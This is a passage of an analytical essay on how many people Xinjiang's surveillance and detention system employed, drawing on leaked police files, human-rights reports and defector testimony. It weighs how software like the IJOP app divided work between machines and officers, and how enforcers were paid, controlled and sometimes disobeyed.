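Urumqi had an estimated 86,000 people in grid management, or about 14 for each of its 6,281 grids and 86 for every camera monitor. Zenz takes the figure from an industry report on a stock-market website and a journal of the city's party school, so it is not an official count. The figure includes police and auxiliaries, so adding it to the police estimate would count many people twice. It also includes volunteers, who may have worked only a few hours a week.

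The government planned to rotate 200,000 Fanghuiju cadres through year-long postings over three years, according to Gulf News' *Beijing’s patronising propaganda in Xinjiang*. Beijing Review (2015), a state magazine, reports that the first 70,000 went out in March 2014 to 8,636 villages, 759 branches of state farms and 931 urban communities, or about seven to each place. So the number in the field at any one time was probably closer to 70,000 than to 200,000.

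These cadres should be counted as enforcers even though they carried no weapons and had ordinary jobs to go back to. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) followed a team from a broadcasting university that arrived in the village of Akeqie Kanle in early 2017. The team hung lanterns for Chinese New Year and promised job training and safe water. Teams like this one also helped send vast numbers of people to jails and camps.

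The "Becoming Family" campaign was even larger. It began in October 2016 with about 110,000 officials, who visited families in southern Xinjiang every two months. Human Rights Watch (2018) found that in December 2017 the authorities sent more than a million cadres to spend a week in people's homes, and early the next year made the stays regular. The state newspaper China Daily (2020), replying to foreign critics of the programme, gives the government's similar figure of 1.1 million officials, paired with 1.6 million local people. Since the government and its critics roughly agree, this number is more reliable than any estimate of the number of police.

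The sources disagree about what the officials were doing. China Daily denies that the programme was for monitoring and says the officials helped people find work and medical care. The officials did help with chores and benefits, but they also recorded each family's political views and religious beliefs and reported anything "unusual". In the essay *Violent Paternalism*, Byler (2018) concludes from fieldwork, interviews and state documents that they assessed whether their hosts should go to a camp. Officials who both helped and assessed a family were enforcers for at least part of the visit.

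Hardly any of the 1.1 million did this full time. Five days every two months is about a twelfth of the year, so on an average day some 90,000 of them would have been in somebody's home. That is nearly as many people as the estimated police force. Some places asked for more time, such as Wensu County, which asked its cadres for at least eight days a month. They went to villagers' houses after a day at the office, taking their own bedding. The government got all this labour without hiring anyone, so none of it appears in the job adverts.

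The adverts also omit the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Zenz found no reliable count for Xinjiang, only a 2013 press report of 70,000 and anecdotal accounts of 200,000. Carrdus thinks 200,000 is feasible because the region has at least seven detachments, each of which could have up to 30,000 troops according to one analysis. But he also compares a detachment to an army regiment, which normally has a few thousand soldiers at most, so the 200,000 figure is doubtful. Even 70,000 would raise the police rate by almost 300 per 100,000 people.

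The figures have other gaps. The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, keeps its staff numbers secret. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation of mostly Han settlers, has its own police, prisons and militia. Zenz and Leibold left out its recruitment in March 2017 but included it in September, while Carrdus says the figure of 478 excludes the Corps. Ordinary government offices also did security work. The Forestry Bureau, for example, ran a camp in Kashgar for a time.

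If the police estimate is about right, and 70,000 Fanghuiju cadres and 90,000 home visitors were working on a typical day in early 2018, police made up well under half of the total. This comparison is very rough, because a cadre could take part in both programmes and much of a home visit had nothing to do with surveillance. Even so, counting only police badly understates how many people the system used.

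### The comparison with East Germany

East Germany is an obvious comparison, since it watched its people about as closely as any state did before modern computers. It had 73,000 regular police in 1989, or about 453 per 100,000 people. Zenz concludes that Xinjiang very likely had more per person. But his estimate for Xinjiang is only 25 per 100,000 higher, and it assumes that 75 per cent of posts were filled. The difference disappears at 70 per cent, which was the rate across the two samples of auxiliary recruitment. It would be better to say that the two had about the same number of police per person.

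Pei says the Stasi, which was separate from the regular police, had 91,000 full-time officers, equal to 0.6 per cent of East Germany's population. Together the two forces had about 1,000 officers per 100,000 people, twice the estimate for Xinjiang. One could take this as evidence that technology let China manage with half as many enforcers per person.

The count for Xinjiang can't be compared directly with the Stasi's, because it includes nobody who corresponds to the Stasi. It leaves out both China's intelligence staff and the cadres. Pei describes China's approach as "distributed surveillance", in which the state gives the work to companies, universities and neighbourhood committees as well as to security agencies. He estimates that the police bureau for domestic security has only about 100,000 agents nationwide, whereas a force as large as the Stasi relative to population would have 8.4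 million. Officials who slept in Uyghur families' homes and reported on their prayers did work similar to a Stasi officer's, but they were on the payroll of a university or state-owned company. The East German total also leaves out unpaid informers.

### What the numbers leave open

Zenz and Leibold argue that Chen hired police partly to provide work, including for poor Uyghurs, as well as to watch people. Xinjiang's economy was doing badly, partly because the security measures drove businesses into bankruptcy. Its larger private companies added only 38,000 jobs between 2014 and 2015, less than half the number of security posts the region advertised in Chen's first year. Auxiliary police usually needed only a middle or high school education, and they received pensions and medical insurance. If Zenz and Leibold are right, the government might have kept employing auxiliaries even if machines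 could do their work, because it also wanted to provide jobs.

It is hard to know how much of the hiring was meant to create jobs, but the main reason was surely that the government wanted to watch everybody. A government that cared only about jobs could have paid people to do other work, such as planting trees, and it would hardly have made a million officials who already had jobs spend their nights in villages.

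The type of work in the adverts is more informative than the total. According to Zenz, auxiliaries mainly went on patrol, often for 24 hours at a stretch, and staffed the new checkpoints, where they scanned phones and checked identity cards. A good part of the hiring boom therefore went into collecting data, the first task in the enforcement chain. This suggests that people were still doing early tasks, not just following up results from machines. But it is hard to tell from a job title how someone spends the day, and the same auxiliary might check cards in the morning and help to arrest someone in the afternoon.

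Staff and technology grew at the same time. Xinjiang's investment in information technology and telecommunications doubled to 10.1 billion RMB in 2014 and reached 13.6 billion in 2016, and the government planned 24 billion for 2017, though not all of it was for surveillance. Staff and technology could have grown together because each new machine created work for people, or because a frightened government expanded both as much as it could. The headcount therefore can't show whether Chen would have hired more police or fewer without the databases and cameras.

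## What police software and leaked files show about the division of work

The best evidence of how software changed police work in Xinjiang is a copy of the IJOP app and several sets of leaked police files, which cover parts of the system between 2015 and 2019. Job adverts show only whom the police wanted to hire. Machines did much of the searching and flagging, but people typed in much of the data and carried out the visits, interrogations and arrests. The alerts also created work for officers, though probably less than data entry and detention did.

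### A borrowed car

The copy of the app that Human Rights Watch obtained dates from November 2017. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it and recreated many of its screens, and the source code showed what was on some others. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. But the researchers had no password and never connected to the IJOP's servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box". The app is therefore good evidence of what the authorities told officers to do, but much weaker evidence of how the central computers selected people to investigate.

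Suppose a man in Kashgar borrows his brother's car and stops for petrol. The man is invented, but the steps come from the app and from leaked files:

| Step | Person or machine |
|---|---|
| An official visits the family and types in their details, including the car's number plate and colour | Person |
| Equipment at the petrol station reads the number plate and the driver's identity card | Machine |
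| The IJOP compares the driver with the registered owner and finds two different people | Machine |
| The IJOP sends an alert to an officer's phone | Machine |
| The officer questions the man, picks a reason from a menu ("borrowed", "rental" and so on) and decides whether he seems suspicious | Person |
| If he does, police interrogate him, and officials decide whether to detain him | Person |

A real case followed much the same steps. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One of them, identified as Ms. T, had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries", and her entry gives the length of the calls in seconds. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister, who said police had interrogated Ms. T about her. Officials then sent Ms. T to a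 camp. Police and other officials seem to have made such decisions without prosecutors or courts. Because the spreadsheet lists only detainees, it can't show how many flagged people officials let go.

Much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple if-then rules like the one in the petrol example, though Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system also used more complex algorithms. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), a leaked notice from the party body that ran the crackdown, reports that the IJOP had found 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account with the same identity card at least three times. This rule only required the computer to count, but local officials then had to review these people one by one and report any detentions within three days.

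### What officials had to type in

The app lists 36 "person types" for officials to look out for. Some are easy to find with a database, such as people who have moved house or whose phone is registered to someone else. Others depend on a visitor or neighbour noticing something. They include people who don't socialise with neighbours and seldom use the front door, people who, in an official's judgement, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", and people who don't take part in activities that the party organises.

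Abnormal electricity use appears on the list twice. Human Rights Watch explains one entry as a flag from the IJOP itself, so the other was presumably for officials to report. If so, officials were still reporting abnormal use even though the system also flagged it.

The data entry could also create further work, because a careless home visit could lead to another. One person type covers households whose electricity meter number is missing from the data that officials collected on a visit. Another covers households where officials find a different number of people from the number reported.

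The IJOP added to officers' work by sending them to investigate the relatives of anyone who had opened a new phone account, gone missing or left the country. The form for these investigations had fields for the names, identity numbers and phone numbers of the relative's own family, so each investigation could supply names for the next.

Some alerts probably came from gaps in the state's own records. When an identity card went "off-grid", meaning that the system had lost track of it, an officer had to find out why. The menu of reasons included "subjected to criminal detention" and "subjected to political education". The IJOP could apparently lose track of people because the government had detained them, and then send officers to look for them.

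People could not always avoid suspicion by changing their habits. Some residents of Urumqi went back to old phones to escape the constant checks, but giving up a smartphone is itself one of the 36 types. Deterrence reduces the number of alerts only if people have safe ways to behave, and the list left them rather few.

EFF, a digital-rights group, concluded from the app that the process was "still manual and labor-intensive". Human Rights Watch quoted an official who said of colleagues working for the IJOP that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". Human Rights Watch thought data collection might later become automatic. That seems realistic for car colours and phone numbers, but it would be much harder to automate finding out why somebody avoids the front door.

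### A week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened after police software flagged someone come from the China Cables, secret documents published in 2019 by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication", but James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched the official templates completely.

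One of the documents is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the IJOP sent the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local authorities in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The Command reported what became of them:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
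| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. The table has no row for people whom officers had cleared, because the Command did not give that number. The 5,508 were people whom officers were "temporarily unable" to detain. Some of the people flagged that week had moved away or died, and other people were using the documents of the dead. Others were officials and university students, whom the Command described as "difficult to handle".

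In one week, local officials locked up two thirds of the people on the computer's list, which hardly left time for careful investigation. The Command also told them to choose a measure according to the tags that the IJOP had attached to each person, with harsher treatment for those in groups with many tags. These facts can make it seem that the computer in effect decided who went to a camp.

But the results differed too much between prefectures for a formula to explain them easily. Hotan put 92 per cent of its flagged people in a camp or in criminal detention, Kashgar 68 per cent, Aksu 58 per cent and Kizilsu only 32 per cent. Kashgar had five times as many flagged people as Hotan but put nobody in criminal detention, while Hotan put 542 people there. The flagged people may have differed between prefectures, and the figures contain mistakes, since the prefectures' totals for people flagged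 exceed the Command's total by 200. But the numbers for the camps and for criminal detention add up correctly, and the most likely explanation is that local officials made different choices.

Four days later, the Command sent out the results of the search for users of the file-sharing app Zapya. According to its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the IJOP had compared the 1.87 million users with lists of unauthorised imams, fugitives, people who had stayed abroad and other suspect groups. This left 40,557 people, about one user in 46. Officials had to check these people "one by one" and report back within three days. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs One by One for Using a Mobile App* presents this as an order to investigate the app's Uyghur users individually, but the order probably covered only the 40,557, because the breakdown by place sent to local officials includes no one else.

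In this case the software clearly saved labour. If each check took three hours and officers worked 12 hours a day, checking 40,557 people in three days would take about 3,400 officers. Checking all 1.87 million users would take about 156,000, more than the whole police force on Zenz's estimate. But no government would have tried to check that many people by hand in three days. The software made the search possible, which created work for thousands of officers rather than making them redundant.

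### Searching phones

Police in Urumqi had two main ways of searching phones. At checkpoints they plugged phones into a device they called an "anti-terrorism sword", which copied contacts and messages and compared files with a list of prohibited ones. They also made residents install an app, Jingwang Weishi, which searched the phone in the background.

The news outlet The Intercept obtained a large police database that includes weekly reports on the plug-in device. The Intercept's *Revealed* describes the records of Qidaowan, a precinct with about 30,000 residents and 40 convenience police stations. Police there searched 1,860 people's phones during one week in March 2018. During one week in April, they searched 2,057 people's phones, scanned 935 faces and sent in 237 intelligence reports, but found no suspects.

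These numbers come to only seven phone searches and three face scans per station per day. One man told Human Rights Watch that police at a traffic stop plugged in his phone and gave it back after five minutes. At that speed, the 2,057 searches would take about 170 hours. If each station had only ten staff who worked 60 hours a week, phone searches would take up less than one per cent of their time. The staff must have spent most of their hours on other things, such as patrols, identity checks and simply being there.

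The anthropologist Darren Byler told The Intercept that the face scans showed the police were using AI "to a significant extent". Three scans a day at each station is rather weak evidence for this, although fixed cameras may have scanned many more faces that aren't in the report's count. Face recognition also left work for the officer. A screenshot of the police app shows five possible matches for one face, the best rated 95.58 per cent likely. The instruction for that match was to arrest the man immediately if he was the right person and otherwise to collect information, so the officer still had to confirm his identity.

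Jingwang Weishi was far more automatic. In 2023 Human Rights Watch analysed a different part of the same database and found that, over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app had searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in total. The app computed a short code, called a hash, from each file on a phone and compared it with the hashes of about 50,000 files that the police considered "violent and terrorist". Identical files have the same hash, so the app could find and report matches without an officer touching the phone. The method is quick and takes little computing power, but it recognises only exact copies of files already on the list.

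The app found matches on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860. These matches were a poor indicator of violence. Of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched, 57 per cent were common religious materials, such as readings of the Quran, and nearly nine per cent had violent content. About 42 per cent of the flagged phones contained something violent or gruesome, but only four per cent had files that called for violence.

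The app's criteria were narrow enough that it saved police far more work than it created. At five minutes each, 11 million searches with the plug-in device would have taken about 917,000 hours, or some 390 officers working 60 hours a week for nine months. If police spent three hours investigating the owner of each flagged phone, the matches created only 4,200 hours of work, which two officers could do in the same period.

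The figure of 390 jobs is still a generous estimate of the labour saved, since the police might never have searched each phone nine times by hand. It also leaves out the people who found and labelled the prohibited files, the list of which had grown to more than 73,000 by 2019.

### How many officers the alerts needed

The files contain no record of how long an officer spent on an alert. With an assumed three hours per person, the 24,412 people flagged in southern Xinjiang in that June week would have taken about 73,000 hours, or 1,220 officers working 60 hours each. The three hours have to cover travel, the visit, the form and any interrogation, and if two officers went together, they would have only an hour and a half. The result depends entirely on this assumption:

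| Hours per flagged person | Total hours | Officers at 60 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 6,100 | 100 |
| 1 | 24,400 | 410 |
| 3 | 73,200 | 1,220 |
| 10 | 244,100 | 4,070 |

Evidence supports both ends of the range in the table. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues could never have finished their checks if they had taken them all seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had just been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they filled in the form and left. That could take well under a quarter of an hour. A proper search took much longer. Police instructions from October 2018 describe officers gathering a household in the living room while cadres and a patrol team looked under the carpets and beds and emptied the cupboards. If five people spent two hours in the house, the search would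 use ten hours of staff time.

Even at ten hours per person, the alerts would have occupied less than four per cent of the estimated 113,000 police in the region. The share would be higher in the four southern prefectures, and officers there had many other duties, so the work may well have felt endless to them. But alerts on this scale can't explain why Xinjiang advertised nearly 100,000 police posts in a year.

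Detention probably required far more labour than investigation. Nearly two in three people flagged in southern Xinjiang that week were sent to a camp, compared with one in ten of those investigated in the invented town described earlier. The secret manual for the camps set a minimum stay of one year, though some former detainees say they got out sooner. If each detainee took two hours of staff time a week, as in the town, the 15,683 people sent to camps that week would need about 520 staff for as long as they stayed. Over a full year this comes to 1.6 million hours, 22 times as much as investigating everyone on the list at three hours each. If they stayed only six months, it would still be 11 times as much.

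Data entry may also have taken more time than the alerts. Local governments told officials to collect information from "everyone in every household". If recording each of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims took ten minutes, a single round would take about 2.2 million hours, or 30 times as long as the June alerts. The ten-minute figure is a guess, and cadres did much of this work during visits they would have made anyway. But even at two minutes per person, a round would take several times as long as the alerts.

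Enforcement required large amounts of human work at the beginning and end. The step in between, where software compared records and sent out names, required the least, so faster software there would save very little labour. A ruler who wanted to cut staff would have to automate the home visits and the guarding, or detain fewer people.

### Replacing workers or making work

Mulvenon, who examined the China Cables, told ICIJ that the IJOP substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment and "infantilizes" the people who carry out its orders. The June figures give this view some support, since nobody could seriously assess thousands of people in a few days. But much of the software consisted of simple rules that the IJOP applied to everybody, and people had decided what those rules would treat as suspicious, such as a borrowed car or a call from a sister.

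A machine can also make an officer's decisions without doing the rest of his work. An officer who detains whoever is on a list decides very little, but he still has to find each person and bring them in. The government then needs just as many officers, even if they no longer need to be good at picking out suspects.

A case from Urumqi shows how an alert could keep creating work even when officers did use their judgment and found no grounds for suspicion. The IJOP sent police a report that a relative of an alleged extremist had been offered free travel in a WeChat group with more than 200 members, along with an instruction to investigate the organisers. The police questioned a Uyghur man who had never heard of the group. He had no criminal record, and they wrote that they did not suspect him. They nevertheless confiscated his phone, sent it to another police unit, and had cadres visit and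 watch his household regularly, with no obvious end. The only apparent reason was that his sister had taken part in an online religious group five months earlier.

Police treated some people less harshly. In another part of the city, they investigated a young woman because a school friend had gone to Stanford and the two sometimes chatted on WeChat, then cleared her. Either software or an informant could have raised the alarm.

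It is hard to say how common such cases were. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* describes research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, according to which officials used the IJOP to assign millions of investigations. But one Urumqi precinct received only 40 IJOP notifications in 2018, fewer than one a week. The two figures may be compatible, since a single notification could cover a whole chat group and alerts also reached neighbourhood committees. Urumqi may also have had fewer alerts than the south, and many of its suspects were already in detention by 2018.

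Much police work needed no alert. In Weihuliang, a precinct in Urumqi, police went looking for migrants from the mostly Uyghur south. In one week they registered 605 of them, investigated 383 and inspected 367 phones. Police could have run the same operation with a paper register. The official who described the hurried checks also said that every area had arrest quotas, and that to meet them he and his colleagues eventually arrested drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Those arrests came from a political demand for detainees, and better software would not have prevented them.

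The software therefore seems to have increased human work mainly because the authorities wanted so many people investigated and detained. Jingwang Weishi searched 1.2 million phones but created very little work, because it reported only exact copies of listed files. The IJOP's looser rules produced tens of thousands of names in a week, and the government chose to lock up most of the people on the list. The government could have used the same computers with a higher threshold for flagging people. But it could hardly have run the campaign at that speed without them, so the technology is also partly responsible for the extra work.

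### Gaps in the leaked files

Multiplying the Command's figures for the June week by 52 would not give a sensible total for the year. The lists that week may have been longer than normal, because a senior official had visited on 19 June and wanted the region to send more data to the prefectures. ICIJ obtained bulletins 2, 9, 14 and 20, which date from 16 to 29 June. The Command must have issued at least 16 others, and nobody outside the government knows how many names they contained or how often the same person appeared twice.

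The Urumqi database is much larger, with close to 250 million rows, but it is also incomplete. It records just over two million checkpoint stops in and around the city over two years, or about 2,700 a day. Qidaowan alone searched nearly 300 people's phones a day in its April week, although it had less than one per cent of Urumqi's 3.5 million residents. Either the precinct was exceptionally strict or the database leaves out most stops. Some of the intelligence reports were padding, so counting them overstates how much useful information police collected.

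Measuring how many jobs technology replaced would require knowing how police did the same tasks before they had it. The available files begin in 2015 and don't record how many hours officers spent on registers, informants and searches before then. They mostly describe 2017 and 2018, when the government was expanding its technology and its detentions at the same time. The latest two years of documents mention more and more IJOP notifications, but the files end in 2019, so they can't show whether the authorities later automated the data entry or gave officers more people to visit.

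## How the enforcers were controlled, and when they disobeyed

The leaked police files record much of what Xinjiang's enforcers did, but little about how willingly they did it. Accounts from former officers and the party's own discipline records are better evidence of that. Most enforcers seem to have complied because the pay was good and they feared ending up in a camp themselves. Cameras and software helped superiors keep junior staff at work, but the party relied on human investigators to control county leaders, who had the most power to disobey.

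### Pay and the price of leaving

Byler's *The Xinjiang Data Police* describes Baimurat, a Kazakh graduate who had not found steady work since moving back to Xinjiang from Kazakhstan. Around December 2016 he saw an advert for assistant police in Qitai county. The authorities compared the job to being a security guard in a shopping mall and paid him nearly 6,000 RMB a month, about three times the minimum wage. At first he thought it was a good job because he "just had to sit there".

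The pay was even more attractive in the poor south. According to Zenz, auxiliaries in mostly Uyghur areas earned about as much as those elsewhere in the region, although disposable income in Kashgar prefecture was only 11,273 RMB per person a year. An auxiliary on the average wage of 4,700 RMB a month earned five times that. (The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because children and others who earn nothing bring down the figure for Kashgar.)

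Uyghurs in southern villages could not easily get permits to live or work in cities, and a police job was one way to leave. Some also thought the job would protect them from persecution, so the crackdown itself made police work more attractive.

Han officers also benefited from the work. The New York Times' *He Helped China Repress Uyghurs. He Says He’s a Victim, Too* describes Zhang Yabo, a Han schoolteacher who became a guard at a detention centre in the Hotan region in late 2014. His pay rose from about $400 a month to $650, and by 2023, as a police officer, he took home $1,250. He also got free parking and faster treatment at hospitals. In CNN's *'Some are just psychopaths'* (2021), a former detective who gave his name only as Jiang says he earned double his normal salary when his force in another part of China sent him to Xinjiang.

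Performance bonuses made up a substantial share of auxiliaries' wages, and superiors cut these bonuses when staff missed their goals. From 2023 Zhang had to produce one lead a week that could justify a detention. He often failed, and his punishment was to write self-criticisms and work 24-hour shifts. Because his superiors judged him by the number of leads, they could punish him without knowing whether he was lazy, unlucky or reluctant.

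Pay alone probably can't explain why people stayed once they knew what the work involved. If an auxiliary's job paid about 50 per cent more than ordinary private work, someone on 4,700 RMB who quit would lose perhaps 1,600 RMB a month. Many people who hated the job might have accepted that loss. But Baimurat's superiors told him and his colleagues that they could not quit. An auxiliary in Kizilsu, a prefecture in the south-west, wrote on a legal advice website in February 2018 that he wanted to resign but his superior had threatened him with a camp. Zenz heard of similar threats from several other sources. How often superiors carried out such threats is unknown, but Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Authorities Detained Uyghur Official Who Quit Due to Injury* reports that one man spent a month in detention after he resigned for health reasons.

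Zhang's case suggests that Han officers could leave more easily, at least in later years. Zenz (2026), in *Xinjiang’s Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, dates his resignation and flight abroad to late 2023. But Giesen, Obermaier and colleagues (2026), in *Escaped Policeman from China Provides an Inside Look at the Police State*, report that he fled during a trip to Germany in August 2025, and The New York Times also dates his asylum request to that summer. If he did resign in 2023, he lived in China for well over a year afterwards and could still go on holiday abroad.

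### Minority recruits

Documents that list recruits by ethnicity are rare. Zenz found them for three rounds of auxiliary recruitment in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, in which 83.2 per cent of those hired were Uyghurs. He warns that the sample is not representative, and it mostly or entirely predates the enormous hiring drive under Chen Quanguo. The figure does fit the later accounts of visitors, who saw large numbers of Uyghur police patrolling the streets and checking other Uyghurs' phones.

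Uyghurs make up close to 90 per cent of the population in southern Xinjiang, so they got slightly less than their share of these jobs. Still, the government put thousands of Uyghurs in police uniform even though it regarded them as a threat. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, see this as a way to co-opt Uyghurs into policing their own people. Hiring them also provided the police with staff who spoke the language and knew the neighbours. In *How I Escaped China's War on Uyghurs*, a memoir in New Lines, a Uyghur poet recalls the Uyghur woman who oversaw the residents of his building for the neighbourhood committee. One morning in June 2017 she phoned and told him and his wife to be at the committee's office in an hour.

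The authorities didn't fully trust these recruits. The Uyghur police whom a visiting academic saw in April 2018 carried no firearms. *‘Chinese Police Deployed Unarmed Uyghurs to Halt Attack’* reports that three unarmed Uyghur auxiliaries died when men with knives and sickles attacked a police station in Kashgar prefecture, while officers inside had weapons. Senior Han officials watched over junior Uyghur ones, and according to Zhang, Uyghur officials had to eat pork to prove their loyalty. An auxiliary with no gun and a Han superior could shirk or look away, but he could hardly turn on the government, so it could employ people whose loyalty it doubted.

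Baimurat trained for several weeks at a boot camp and later had to memorize rules about the camps. After some months he found out that the people he was stopping for phone checks were going to a converted middle school with watchtowers and an electric fence. One day his superiors sent him to help move nearly 600 people there from the county jail. He shackled their hands and feet and put black hoods over their heads. One old woman couldn't walk, so the auxiliaries dragged her to a bus while she screamed. The authorities also detained his cousin over a video that was already on a second-hand phone when the cousin bought it. Baimurat felt very bad about his part in this, but he kept doing the job until he escaped in 2018.

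Zhang says that Uyghur assistants carried out many of the most abusive tasks and that low-ranking Han officers like him were innocent. He has a motive to believe this, because it clears him of blame. Jiang, who came from outside the region, says he and his colleagues kicked and beat detainees until they knelt on the floor crying.

### How superiors watched their staff

The IJOP app scored officials, logged their location and gave supervisors a screen summarising their subordinates' work across its three main functions: collecting data, filing reports and carrying out investigations. Human Rights Watch (2019) had the app but no records of its use, so its analysis can't show how often a bad score led to punishment.

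Baimurat's experience is stronger evidence that technology frightened enforcers into working. He and his colleagues watched banks of screens in a convenience police station while staff in a command centre watched them through other cameras. "If we stopped looking, we would be punished," he said. When a colleague gave a cigarette to a Uyghur detainee in view of the cameras, an officer took the colleague away, and Baimurat never saw him again. Whether somebody saw this on camera or another member of staff reported it, the people who remained had good reason to behave as if they were always being watched.

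This kind of monitoring could be quite easy to fool. A woman under house arrest told Human Rights Watch that her minders photographed her doing various things around the house, went home, and later sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had taken them on different days. Better software could have caught this by checking the time and place of each photograph, but technology was probably better at making enforcers turn up than at making them try. Software would have had much more trouble with the official who rushed through his checks on missing villagers, because he had visited the right people and filled in every form. The padded intelligence reports in the Urumqi police database raise the same problem, since a supervisor who counts reports rewards people for sending useless ones.

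The party also watched its officials without using computers. *‘Absolutely No Mercy’* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019), which is based on the leaked Xinjiang Papers, reports that secret teams of investigators toured the region looking for people who were not doing enough. In a village near Kashgar, Los Angeles Times reporters saw posters that announced an inspection of local cadres and invited villagers to report on them, according to *‘Will they let us live?’* (2020), reposted by Turkistan Times. The police chief in NextShark's *Xinjiang Police Chief Reportedly Detained for Worrying About Dying Uyghurs* had helped lead the crackdown. He reportedly got into trouble for remarks at a party about deaths in a camp, which suggests that another guest informed on him.

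According to official statistics, in 2017 the party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang for offences in the "fight against separatism", over 20 times as many as in 2016. These figures don't measure how much disobedience there was, because the party may have become stricter while its members behaved much as before. As a rough guide to the risk, there was about one investigation for every 90 of the 1.1 million officials in the home-visit campaign, although the two groups only partly overlap. Most officials probably knew, or had at least heard of, someone under investigation.

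### The county leader who freed detainees

In the most serious act of disobedience on record, Wang Yongzhi quietly ordered the release of more than 7,000 detainees. Wang, a Han official who had grown up in southern Xinjiang, ran Yarkand, a county of 900,000 people, nearly all Uyghurs. He had seemed enthusiastic when the mass detentions began. He had built two large detention facilities, put 20,000 people in them, and more than doubled spending on security measures such as checkpoints and surveillance.

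Wang vanished from public view after September 2017, and about six months later the party announced that it was investigating him. Officials across Xinjiang had to listen to readings of the internal report on his case and of his 15-page confession. The report's main charge was that he had "refused to round up everyone who should be rounded up". The party kept this charge from the public and portrayed him as corrupt.

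If the 7,000 came from the 20,000 in his new facilities, Wang freed more than a third of the people held there. No auxiliary could have done anything comparable. But 7,000 is less than one per cent of a million, a common estimate of the number detained across the region, and Ramzy and Buckley do not report whether the authorities detained these people again. The authorities stopped Wang within months of the start of the mass detentions.

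Wang's reasons seem to have been mostly practical. He expected the detentions to cause unrest and damage ethnic relations. He also worried that with so many people of working age in camps, he would miss his poverty-reduction targets and lose a chance at promotion. But he may have confessed under duress, and the party would have vetted the confession, so it is poor evidence of what he thought. It is better evidence that the releases happened, because the party had little reason to invent a senior official's defiance and then describe it to his colleagues.

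Gu Wensheng, the Han leader of another southern county, also resisted, and the party jailed him for trying to slow the detentions and protect Uyghur officials. It also accused Uyghur officials of shielding other Uyghurs. Chen moved hundreds of officials from northern Xinjiang to the south to help enforce the crackdown, including 62 to Yarkand. Wang privately complained that they didn't know how to work with the locals. More outsiders came from other parts of China for short postings. Jiang heard that 150,000 police assistants had come this way, but that is more than Zenz's estimate for the region's entire police force, so the figure is either wrong or a total for many rotations.

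Fear of superiors could also lead to more repression than the leadership knew about. Zhang told Zenz that when he worked at the headquarters of Hotan County's camps in 2019, county officials routinely hid the true number of detainees from their superiors. They had orders to detain people on a huge scale, but large numbers made their county look unstable, and they could be punished for that too. This is only one man's account, but if it is correct, the region's leaders did not fully control how many people their officials locked up, and the officials erred toward locking up too many.

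### Defectors and leaks

An official of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group, told The New York Times that Zhang was the only one of China's millions of police officers to come forward with the truth. The official left out Jiang, who spoke anonymously in 2021, and Baimurat, if auxiliaries count. But even three is very few for a force of perhaps 113,000.

The others were not necessarily content. Zhang says that after he applied for asylum, the authorities froze his bank accounts, called him a traitor and harassed his family. Baimurat could leave only because he had become a citizen of Kazakhstan before he returned to China. In mid-2018 he went secretly to Kazakhstan's visa office in Urumqi and begged the staff for help, and they issued him a new travel document. A Uyghur auxiliary with only a Chinese passport, or none, could not have left this way.

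These witnesses also have reasons to play down what they did. Zhang denies that he ever mistreated anyone. Jiang admits that he often had to play "bad cop" in interrogations but says he avoided the worst violence. Zhang gave The New York Times copies of his police identification and pay records, but the newspaper could not establish exactly what he had done in Xinjiang. CNN could not confirm Jiang's account either, though many details matched what two former detainees had told it.

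The testimony is fairly good evidence of how pay, quotas and threats worked where these men served, especially where their accounts agree. It can't show what share of enforcers were reluctant, because people who flee and then speak out are presumably far more troubled by the work than the average enforcer. Some people who publicise these accounts overstate what they show. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026) quotes Zenz, who works for this advocacy group, as saying that Zhang's testimony confirms "beyond doubt" that forced labour continued after the mass internment. Testimony from one officer in one area can support that claim, but it isn't enough to prove it for the whole region.

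Officials who leaked documents did more to expose the system. The Xinjiang Papers contain 403 pages, including almost 200 pages of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader, and others. They came from a member of the Chinese political establishment who hoped to stop Xi and other leaders from escaping blame. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, lists the origins of the main sets of documents:

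| Documents | First published | How they got out |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Papers | 2019 | Anonymous source, through intermediaries |
| China Cables | 2019 | Anonymous source in Xinjiang, through an exiled Uyghur |
| Xinjiang QQ Files | 2019 | Local social networks, without hacking |
| Karakax List | 2020 | Anonymous source in Xinjiang, through the same exile |
| Urumqi Police Database | 2021 | Unclear whether someone leaked or hacked it |
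| Xinjiang Police Files | 2022 | Hacking |

At least three of these six sets appear to have depended on an insider who broke the rules. The last set came from a hacker rather than an insider. The hacker broke into the police computers of two counties and took thousands of photographs, along with personal data on about 286,000 people, almost the entire population of one of the counties. An automated system might have fewer whistleblowers but still lose more information in a single theft.

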